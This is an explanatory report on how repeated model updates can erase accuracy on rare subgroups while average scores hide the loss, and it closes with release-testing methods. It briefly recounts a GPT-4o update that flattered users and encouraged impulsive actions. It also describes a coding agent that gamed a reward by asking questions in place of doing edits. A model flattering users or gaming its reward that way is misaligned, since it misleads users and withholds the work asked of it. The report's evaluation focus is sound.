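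If frequency is the main cause, each subgroup should lose more skill as its share falls, and subgroups with the same share should lose similar amounts. With the constants used earlier, the resting-level model predicts skills of 0.80, 0.29 and 0.04 for the three sets that appear in the stream, and 0 for the one that doesn't, if the updates continue for long enough. If similarity or difficulty matters more, the same subgroups should do worst in all four runs, whatever their share. The results could also show how much of the variation comes from each factor.

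A second version could vary the number of launch examples separately, for instance 20 for half of the subgroups and 200 for the rest. This would show whether rarity at launch or rarity in the updates causes more forgetting. A third could add similar messages with a different label for some randomly chosen subgroups, and measure how these messages affect forgetting at each frequency.

Labelled data would be the main expense, since every subgroup needs enough cases to serve as the common one in turn. Experiments with invented facts avoid this cost. Researchers could write biographies of fictitious people and randomly decide how often each person appears in later training. Random names and birthplaces would have no natural differences in difficulty or label quality. Some real subgroups also resemble each other more than others do, and invented people would not have this unevenness. The effect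 of frequency might therefore be much easier to see than in a company's inbox.

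## Why does an overall score fail to show the loss?

According to Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), developers judge each new release of a language model almost entirely by its average accuracy. An average over all test cases can stay level, or even rise, while accuracy on a rare subgroup collapses.

### A worked example

Suppose complaints about faulty chargers have their own label and make up 1% of the support inbox. The company tests every version of its classifier on 10,000 messages, 100 of them about chargers. After some weeks of nightly training, the results look like this:

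| | Test cases | Right before | Right after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger complaints | 100 | 90 | 60 | −30 points |
| All other messages | 9,900 | 8,910 | 8,960 | +0.5 points |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,020 | +0.2 points |

**Weighting by frequency** does most of the damage. The overall score multiplies each subgroup's change by its share of the test cases:

$$\Delta A = 0.01 \times (-30) + 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx +0.2 \text{ points}$$

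Losing 30 correct answers therefore lowers the overall score by only 0.3 points. If the classifier got every charger complaint wrong, the total drop would still be only 0.9 points. This weighting suits a company that wants to know how many messages reach the wrong queue, but a misrouted safety report counts no more than a misrouted refund request.

**Gains on other messages** can cancel out what remains of the drop in the overall score. To offset the loss on charger complaints, the classifier has to get only about 30 more of the 9,900 other messages right, a gain of about 0.3 points. Gains of that size are likely because the company trains the classifier every night to do better on common messages. The same training steps can produce both the gain and the loss.

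**Sampling noise** would make the loss hard to see even without any gains. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 cases, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 points, as large as the whole effect of the charger complaints. If the company draws a fresh sample for each version, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing both versions on the same messages helps, because only the messages on which one version is right and the other wrong add noise. With 80 such messages, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 points, but with 600 it is about 0.24, and a fall of 0.3 points would again be easy to dismiss.

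The loss is much clearer in the charger complaints alone. On those 100 messages, the 30-point fall has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Averaging these results with those from 9,900 other messages hid the fall.

### Test sets drawn from recent traffic

A test set drawn from last week's messages may contain hardly any charger complaints. If the company stops selling the charger and complaints about it fall to 0.2% of the inbox, a sample of 1,000 recent messages will contain two on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. The overall score also rises from about 90.2% to 90.4% with no change in the classifier, because the test set now has fewer of the messages that the classifier handles badly.

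Charger complaints become scarce in the nightly training data at the same time. In the resting-level model, a smaller share of the training data leads to lower long-run skill. The test set therefore loses its charger complaints just when the classifier is most likely to forget how to handle them. Test-then-train evaluation has the same weakness. A fixed reference set avoids the problem if it was large enough from the start.

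### What a class-balanced average fixes

A class-balanced average gives each label's accuracy equal weight. If the classifier has ten labels, the 30-point fall on charger complaints lowers this average by 3 points. The other nine labels gain 0.5 points each, which adds back 0.45, so the average falls by about 2.6 points, which an engineer would probably notice.

The class-balanced average shows the loss only because the subgroup has its own label. Suppose instead that accuracy falls by 30 points on messages in Portuguese, which make up 1% of every label. Each label's accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, and so does the class-balanced average. The company could average by language if it records languages, but this kind of average can't show a loss in a subgroup that nobody has defined.

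| Cause of masking | Does a class-balanced average fix it? |
|---|---|
| Weighting by frequency | Yes, if the subgroup has its own label |
| Gains that cancel losses | Only in part, since three other labels that gain 10 points each would still hide the loss |
| Sampling noise | No, it usually adds noise, because a few rare cases now carry as much weight as thousands of common ones |
| Few rare cases in recent traffic | No, and a label with no test cases has no score to average |
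| Testing only at the end of an update | No, because the average describes only the version under test |

In the worked example, the extra noise is tolerable. If the nine other labels have equal numbers of messages, the standard error rises from 0.3 to 0.4 points. With only 10 charger complaints in the test set, the standard error would be about 1 point.

### Negative flips

Even the accuracy on charger complaints is an average. The new version might fail on ten complaints about overheating chargers that the old version got right, and fix ten of the old version's errors on complaints about loose plugs. Accuracy would stay at 90%, although the new version would now get some of the most dangerous cases wrong.

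Comparing two versions case by case reveals such exchanges. A negative flip is a test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all N test cases that flip in this direction:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\right]$$

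Here $y_i$ is the right label for case i, the two $\hat{y}_i$ are the versions' answers, and the term in bold is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Positive flips go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can stay the same whether no cases flip or thousands do.

Yan and colleagues compared two image networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. If those differences were split evenly between losses and gains, replacing one network with the other would make 5.2% of the answers newly wrong and another 5.2% newly correct. The losses would not be forgetting, because neither network had started from the other's weights. A negative flip rate therefore measures all the correct answers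 users lose in an update, not only those lost to forgetting.

Models with similar accuracy can have different numbers of negative flips. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network and penalised it for outputs that differed from the old version's, especially on cases the old version had got right. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed close to 30%.

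Flips are more likely when margins are small, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out, and when an update adds new classes. Sheng and Lu found that, across six updates of open-weight language models, the old version's low confidence explained only part of the flips, and a smaller part on harder tasks. In one flip, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

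Gains elsewhere can't cancel losses in the negative flip rate, but a loss in a rare subgroup still barely changes it. In the worked example, the 30 lost charger complaints add 0.3 points to the rate. If the update also flips 3% of the other messages from right to wrong, the total is about 3.3%, and the engineers can't tell from that figure that charger complaints were affected. They would have to compute the rate for each subgroup to find the loss.

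The two papers also use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, while Sheng and Lu divide by only those the old version got right. If no charger complaint went from wrong to right, the rate for those complaints is 30% by Yan and colleagues' definition and 33% by Sheng and Lu's. The definitions differ much more for a subgroup that started with low accuracy.

#### Early evidence from language models

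In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues reported that updates with smaller net gains had more negative flips. They trained small LoRA adapters for particular tasks on an old language model, then trained new ones for the same tasks on its successor. The table gives their results on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. The last column shows negative flips divided by the old version's accuracy.

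| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips, all questions | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |

Llama 2 was 0.17 points more accurate than Llama 1, but it failed on about one in seven of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly. Someone looking only at accuracy would think that almost nothing had changed.

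The evidence linking small gains to many flips is weaker. Phi 1 had few right answers to lose, and its flip rate is no longer the lowest when divided by its accuracy. Both updates with small changes also belong to the Llama family, since Vicuna is built on Llama, so the pattern could come from the models rather than the size of the gain. These updates also replaced the whole base model, so they resemble full retraining more than nightly updates.

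Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found the same masking when a model continued from its own weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions and tested it on four other tasks, including science questions and arithmetic. On those tasks, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its overall score rose by 0.05 percentage points.

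An average over several tests can also hide one bad result. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a smaller model on 1,024 examples of a new task at several learning rates. At a rate of 0.000003, average accuracy on the four other tests fell by 3.0 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected test fell by 19.6. The model kept 82% of its earlier correct answers. At a rate thirty times lower, it kept 97% and learned the new task slightly better. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

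### Losses and gains across many language models

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) ran the largest case-by-case study of this kind, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They tested nearly 30 combinations of a model and a type of further training on 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subject areas, checking whether the model answered each question correctly before and after the training. They argue that averages are a poor way to measure knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

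#### Correcting for guesses

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so a model can be right by luck before training and wrong by bad luck afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a has lucky guesses on a fraction (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the losses they expect from chance:

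$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

They subtract this from the observed share of lost answers and count any negative result as zero. They correct the share of gained answers in the same way.

In the paper's example, accuracy on questions with four options falls from 80% to 70%, and the observed loss is 10%. The paper gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but its formula gives 8%. Lucky guesses before training make up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.3 gives 2%, which is subtracted from the observed 10%.

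The example is also unrealistic, because a loss of exactly 10% means that the model gained no answers, and a model that guesses would get some right by luck. Under the paper's assumptions, a fall in score from 80% to 70% means that the share of answers the model knows drops by 13.3 points, from 73.3% to 60%. If the model learned nothing new, then with guessing, about 15% of answers would change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The correction turns these into a 13% loss and a 3% gain. The loss is close to the true value, but the gain never happened.

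#### What the models lost

The table shows the corrected results as percentages of the questions in each group. It leaves out some models, including two specialised in mathematics that had larger overall losses, of 12.9% and 21.4%.

| Further training | Lost overall | Lost in culture | Lost in knowledge | Gained in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code (Qwen2.5) | 6.4–8.0 | 8.8–11.7 | 3.8–13.7 | 2.4–3.4 |
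| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5) | 6.7–8.5 | 11.7–16.5 | 6.8–23.4 | 15.9–19.0 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4–9.3 | 15.7–29.0 | 11.7–20.1 | 22.1–35.0 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 3.7–12.1 | 2.0–5.7 | 9.4–12.0 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 0.7–49.9 | 2.5–33.8 | 0.9–14.7 |

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with spikes in culture and knowledge. Harmon and colleagues conclude that successive rounds of training do not automatically erode what a model learned earlier, contrary to a common claim. Larger models usually forgot less. Averaging the weights of the old and new versions did not reliably reduce forgetting.

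The pattern in the worked example also occurred in a real model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, after instruction tuning. Over all groups, the model lost 8.0% of the answers and gained 8.9%, so its overall score rose by about one point. In the knowledge group, it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%, so its score fell by about 18 points, but gains in mathematics and logic offset this fall in the overall score.

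The group names are broader than the tasks in them. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly because they showed similar trends in forgetting, which tends to exaggerate the differences between groups. They did not measure how common each subject was in the training data, so the spikes are evidence of masking but not evidence that rare cases are forgotten more.

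Some of the lost answers were probably not lost knowledge either. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, or gave a number where the test expected a letter. The models' wording was also partly random, so the same model could answer a question differently the second time. Further training seems to have left INTELLECT-2 almost unchanged, yet it lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. This suggests that such noise is small for a strong model, though it could be larger for a weak one.

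### Losses between tests

A loss can also appear and disappear between two tests. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, trained image networks on a series of tasks while replaying stored photographs from earlier ones. Researchers usually test such networks at the end of each task, but De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of a new one, then partly recovered, and called this the stability gap.

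To measure it, they recorded the lowest accuracy that each old task reached at any time after the network had learned it, and averaged these minimums:

$$\text{average minimum} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\;\min_{n>t_j} a_{n,j}$$

Here k is the current task, $a_{n,j}$ is the accuracy on task j after training step n, and $t_j$ is the step at which training on task j ended. On a series of 20 tasks, each with five classes of photograph, the network's average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. The average minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so the network had at some point failed almost completely on a typical old task. Accuracy on a task could fall by an average of 57 percentage points within ten steps.

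Testing less often hid part of the drop. The average minimum accuracy was 1.4% when the model was tested every 10 steps and 3.6% when it was tested every 1,000. Even fairly infrequent tests would have shown most of this collapse, as long as some came in the middle of a task. In another experiment, De Lange and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by a different angle for each task, and the gap grew as the tasks became less alike.

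The gradient formula suggests why replay doesn't prevent the drop. When a new task begins, the network already fits the replayed examples, so the gradient of their loss is close to zero, while the gradient of the loss on the new examples is large. Replay begins to counteract the new updates only after the old answers have got worse.

#### Later work on the stability gap

Much of the temporary loss seems to occur in the final layer, which turns a network's features into labels. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, 2024) compared this layer with a simpler classifier that used the same features but gave each photograph the label whose average features were closest to its own. On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks, old tasks lost up to 54% of their accuracy with the ordinary final layer. With the simpler classifier, they lost only 14% when it computed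 its averages from all the old photographs, and 24% when it used a memory of 2,000 photographs. Most of the knowledge that seemed lost was therefore still in the features.

Łapacz and colleagues also cite work that found a stability gap in the further pretraining of language models, and in networks that keep training on all their old data. The gap appeared even when every task came from the same distribution. That finding matters most for nightly updates, which seldom switch abruptly from one task to another.

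*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the same pattern in programs that learn to balance a pole by trial and error. The three tasks had the same physics, but each presented the pole's position and speed in a different mathematical form. The programs could practise all earlier tasks as much as the new one, and the researchers tested them every 15 steps early in each task. With all four learning methods, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then partly or fully recovered.

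The researchers then measured performance at points on a straight line between the weights saved before and after training on a new task. For two of the four methods, performance on the first task stayed high along the whole line, although it had dropped during training. In these two cases, training could therefore have avoided the drop by changing the weights along a different path.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on new common-sense questions and testing it after each pass through them. The model quickly learned the new answers while its retention of old behaviour dropped, and retention then partly recovered. Training methods that taught the model all the new examples still left it with different levels of retention.

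These experiments tracked whole tasks, so they don't show whether the temporary drop is deeper for rare subgroups. How much the drop matters depends on which versions reach users. If a company trains in private and releases only the final version, a temporary drop during training doesn't affect users. If it releases a new version every night but tests once a month, users may use every version between tests. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive each day, about 100 of them charger complaints, and accuracy on those complaints falls from 90% to 60% for ten days before returning to 88%. The monthly test would show a two-point loss on charger complaints, after the classifier had sent about 300 more of them to the wrong queue.

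## What is known from systems in use?

Some companies update their deployed models every day, or every few hours, with data from their users. They have explained fairly openly how these updates work, but have published very little about how the updates affect rare cases.

### Models that train on live data

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. Cursor says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. It also says it trains the model on whether programmers accept or reject the predictions, and releases new versions throughout the day. When Cursor described the process, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

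One new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). A model that stopped making suggestions in rare programming languages, where programmers reject most of them, would help produce these figures. It would also get no more feedback on those languages, because programmers can't accept or reject suggestions that never appear. The published averages neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

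*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's agent for longer coding tasks. The engineers turn users' responses into rewards, adjust all the model's weights, and release the new version if sets of test tasks show no significant regression. In an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users, the improved model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These figures are averages, so a steep loss in one rarely used programming language would barely change them.

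Jackson and colleagues caught one unwanted change because it affected a rate they were already tracking. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. When its editing rate began to fall, the engineers changed the reward. The change in behavior came from a badly designed reward rather than from forgetting.

LinkedIn's engineers warn in *LiRank* (2024) that a ranking model may forget what it learned earlier if each round of training continues from the last version's weights. They therefore penalise changes that take the model away from either the last version or the original one. Without the link to the original, small changes in the same direction could add up round after round. However, the penalty also depends on the curvature of the loss over all the original training data, so, as with EWC, weights that matter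 only to a rare subgroup probably get little protection. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) describes an earlier LinkedIn method that also uses the previous model to limit forgetting. Its developers wanted to avoid retraining on all the data, which took longer as the data grew.

### Recommender systems

Recommenders should forget some things, because much of what they learn soon stops being useful. In *KuaiRecV2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 30 days of logs from Kuaishou, a video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. They trained a recommender on one day of data at a time and kept testing it on clicks from Day 1. At first, the video the user had clicked was among the model's top 50 suggestions in 39.1% of cases. This fell to 17.9% after training on Day 2 and 0.2% after Day 7. Replaying 5% of the earlier data raised the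 last figure to only 3.2%.

The recommendation pool contains only videos uploaded in the past seven days. By Day 7, the only videos left from the Day 1 pool were those uploaded on Day 1, so much of this forgetting may have been harmless. Turnover explains the drop on Day 2 less well, because the pool still held six of the original seven days' uploads. The benchmark can't show whether occasional users lost more than others, because Li and colleagues kept only users with at least 100 interactions in the month, and those users averaged about 3,900.

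#### Occasional users

The best evidence on occasional users comes from Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Memory for Generative Recommendation*. They divided Amazon reviews of games, CDs and toys into five periods with equal numbers of interactions, and fine-tuned a recommender called TIGER on each new period's data alone. They also divided users into five groups by how active they had been. On toys, between the first two periods, recommendations improved for active users but got worse for the three least active groups, and the overall score fell.

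The table covers plain fine-tuning over a longer time. It shows the share of cases in which the user's next product was among the model's top ten suggestions, in the first and last of four test periods.

| Products | Two most active groups | Change | Three least active groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 4.40% to 2.99% | −32% | 7.72% to 4.88% | −37% |
| CDs | 1.88% to 2.11% | +12% | 4.25% to 3.73% | −12% |
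| Toys | 5.05% to 2.51% | −50% | 9.03% to 6.72% | −26% |

Scores fell more for the less active users on games and CDs, but more for the active users on toys. These changes are also hard to attribute to forgetting. Each period has its own test cases, and the researchers regrouped the users each time, so a score could fall because the later purchases were harder to predict.

Comparing two training methods within the same period avoids that problem. On games and CDs, replaying as many old examples as new ones gave less active users better recommendations than plain fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, but gave active users worse ones in six. One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning on new data alone had harmed the less active users. On toys, however, replay made recommendations worse for both groups in every period. The experiments used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences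 may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues also found that the gradients from active and inactive users conflicted in the ordinary recommender. Their remedy adds a memory of extra weights and uses only a few of them for each user, so that different kinds of behaviour interfere less. It improved on plain fine-tuning for both groups in all 12 comparisons. Inactive users gained more percentage points every time, but their relative gain was larger in only seven of the 12.

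Each of these inactive users contributes little data, but the published averages imply that together they supplied roughly two-thirds of the test cases. Harm to them would therefore show up in the overall score, unlike harm to a rare subgroup such as customers with overheating batteries. The recommender also performed better for them than for active users throughout.

#### Features missing from recent data

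In *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied models that estimate whether a user will click on an item. These models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each feature, such as the product category "personal care". If the new data contain no personal care products, that embedding stays the same while the layers that use it change. When such products return, the old embedding may no longer fit the rest of the model.

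In one study, researchers updated a model ten times on Avazu, a public collection of mobile advertising logs. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked case above an unclicked one. AUC was lower on cases whose features had been missing for more updates. Replaying old cases that contained those features raised it, especially after short absences, which suggests that absence caused some of the loss. But features that are missing for a long time are usually also rare, so the model may never have learned them well, and replay gives it extra practice on them.

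Replaying every such case takes too much memory, so Wang and colleagues developed a method that prioritizes features that have been absent only briefly, which seem more likely to return. On another set of advertising logs, it left out about 10% of the missing features, mostly those absent longest. This is sensible for average accuracy, but a rare and important subgroup could be among the first left out.

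*An Incremental Update Framework for Online Recommenders with Data-Driven Prior* (2023) reports that adding prior information to a click-prediction model raised AUC by 0.95% on the least common 80% of items and by 0.11% on the rest. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better retention and how much from better learning, since prior information helps with both.

### A hospital model under simulated updating

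Clinical models change much more slowly, and one obstacle is regulation. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, note that the rules don't clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation.

Researchers tested several ways of updating a neural network, using the records of 143,049 patients from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, the network used 91 pieces of information, including laboratory tests and blood transfusions, to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. No doctor used these predictions to treat patients.

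Some versions of the model trained at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. Others trained only when a statistical test detected a change in the incoming data, and these versions performed better. The paper reports that the best setting was an update every 120 days with data from the previous 60. But the longest fixed interval tested was 60 days, so the 120 days may instead be the amount of data in each update, which ranged from 7 to 270 days.

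Longer training led to forgetting and overfitting, in which a model fits its training cases so closely that it does worse on new ones. "Longer" seems to mean more passes through the same data, because the researchers varied the number of passes, among other settings. The result is therefore a reason to limit training on each batch of recent patients. It doesn't show that updating more often, or using older records, causes forgetting. The main text doesn't separate forgetting from overfitting, although the two need different remedies.

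Training on every hospital stay worked better than training only on those the model had predicted correctly. The second approach would exclude many stays from any subgroup the model already predicted poorly, leaving even less training data for subgroups that were already small.

#### The reported gain

The paper reports that updating raised AUROC (another name for AUC) by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a model that never changed. This figure is not credible as it stands. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Yet the paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model on five groups of diagnoses. Updating may have improved performance, but the size of the gain is unknown.

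#### Results for groups of patients

The study also reports some results by subgroup. After one hospital changed how often it used a blood test called BNP, the AUROC of a model that had not been updated fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for respiratory diseases. These losses came from distribution shift and show that diagnostic groups can fare very differently. However, the main text reports the benefits of updating only for all patients together.

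A separate experiment comes closer to partial forgetting. As Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on more and more data from community hospitals, it became steadily worse at predicting deaths in academic hospitals. The harmed group was the more common one, since the academic hospitals had more than twice as many patient stays as the community hospitals. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that the content of the new data can matter more than a group's size.

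### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem.

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations and a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their doubts.

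OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. The next day, the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

No one has shown that the sycophancy in OpenAI's updated model came from forgetting rare cases. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also says it trains each update from a pretrained base model, so this one may not have started from the previous version's weights.

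In this case, a company with many tests, expert reviewers and a live trial still released a harmful change because no test measured sycophancy directly. The sycophancy affected enough conversations for users to notice within two days. Users might have taken far longer to report a similar failure that occurred in one conversation in ten thousand, or might never have reported it.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

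None of these cases directly shows an online-updated model in live use forgetting a rare subgroup. The recommender studies used logged data, the hospital study simulated deployment, and Cursor published averages.

Operators seldom publish results by subgroup. They may not have defined the subgroups, and they have little commercial reason to publicize a loss that customers haven't noticed. An A/B test may also be too small to detect such a loss. With 100,000 users on each version, a subgroup with a 0.1% share has about 100 users on each. If its success rate fell from 80% to 70%, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so engineers could easily mistake the drop for chance.

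Operators also rarely keep the old model versions they would need to tell forgetting from distribution shift. A company that released a version every five hours would produce about 1,750 a year. Even if it kept them all, it would need old cases to test them on, and it may have deleted those to protect users' privacy. For hospital models, correct labels also often arrive late.

Many of the relevant users also drop out of the data. The Yelp dataset in *Capturing User Interests from Data Streams for Continual Sequential Recommendation* (2025) has 104,281 users in the initial training data, but only about 3,700 of them appear in the first update, after the researchers removed users with few interactions. The test cases for that update come from the same users, so they don't measure how well the model would still serve the other 96%. In a live system, some of those people may have left because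 the recommendations got worse, and the data would then lack evidence of that decline.

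## How should known rare subgroups be tested across many updates?

OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. A company worried about battery reports likewise has to test its classifier on battery reports, with enough of them to tell a loss from chance. It can do so in six steps:

1. Choose subgroups by how much harm an error does, as well as by size.
2. Collect a reference set in which those subgroups have a much larger share than in ordinary traffic.
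3. Keep the reference set out of training.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
5. Count the answers that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right.
6. Release the new version only if the counts meet thresholds set before the update.

### Choosing the subgroups

A subgroup's share of traffic is a poor guide to how much its errors matter. Suppose misrouting a battery report does 500 times as much harm as misrouting a refund request. Battery reports make up only 0.1% of messages, but a 30-point fall in accuracy on them would do as much harm as a 15-point fall on everything else. The factor of 500 is a judgement, and the safety team is probably better placed to make it than the engineers are.

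A subgroup that resembles a common one but needs a different label may also belong on the list because of interference, even if its errors are only moderately harmful. The list should stay short because each entry needs its own labelled cases and adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Building the reference set

A random sample would contain too few battery reports, so the engineers should collect a fixed number of cases, say 400, from each subgroup on the list and add a random sample of ordinary messages. To get an overall score from this set, they have to weight each subgroup's accuracy by its real share of traffic.

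A test set of battery reports drawn from the safety team's queue would consist mostly of reports that the classifier routed correctly. The launch version would score close to 100% on it instead of its true 80%, and the set would lack the harder reports. Reports that other teams forwarded by hand help fill this gap, as does a manual search through the refunds queue.

Keeping the test set out of training also means keeping it out of the replay memory and the data used to choose a learning rate. A customer's follow-up messages can be near copies of a test case, so it is safer to set aside all of that customer's messages. The engineers should also save the weights of the model versions they will want to compare, along with the code that prepares messages for those versions.

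### How many cases?

The significance level of a test is the chance of an alarm when accuracy has not changed. Its power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size. For a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, at the 5% level and with 80% power, comparing two versions on separate samples takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

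cases per version. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 cases per version. If charger complaints make up 1% of traffic, a random sample would need about 68,000 messages to include that many.

Testing both versions on the same cases takes far fewer. If a share l of the answers goes from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, the number of cases is

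$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{l+g}+0.84\sqrt{l+g-(l-g)^2}\,\right]^2}{(l-g)^2}$$

With 6% lost and 1% gained, this comes to about 220 cases in total.

| Fall in accuracy | Answers lost | Answers gained | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11% | 1% | 90 |
| 5 points | 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 5 points | 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 2 points | 3% | 1% | 780 |

Detecting a five-point fall takes twice as many cases if answers often flip between right and wrong in both directions, as they do when a model guesses on multiple-choice tests. Engineers can use earlier updates to estimate how often answers flip.

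### McNemar's test

The usual test for paired results is one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the cases on which exactly one version is right. If the two versions are equally accurate, each of these cases is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that out of 220 charger complaints, the new version loses 13 and gains 2. The statistic is 121/15, or about 8.1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.5% of the time. If the new version had lost 40 and gained 29, the net loss would still be 11, but the statistic would be only about 1.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 19% of the time.

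Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version that checks only for losses. It calculates the chance that 15 fair tosses would give 13 or more heads, which is 0.4%. They developed it for language models altered to run faster. In one case, storing some of a model's internal numbers less precisely lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points across several benchmarks, and the exact test gave a probability of about 0.00002. They also calculate that treating the two scores as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for a model with 50% accuracy and 10% flips.

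Some flips would happen without an update. Kübler and colleagues note that a language model can answer the same question differently on different hardware, or when the server processes it alongside different requests, even with random sampling turned off. Running the old version twice shows how many flips to expect from these causes alone.

McNemar's test gives losses and gains equal weight, which may not suit a safety team. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) studies the related problem of when to replace a stored prediction with a newer one. One of its rules replaces the old label only if the new one is more probable by a set factor. That factor is the harm of a new error divided by the benefit of a correction. A company could apply the same idea to releases. If losing a battery report matters three times as much as gaining one, a release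 would need more than three times as many gains as losses.

### Setting the release threshold

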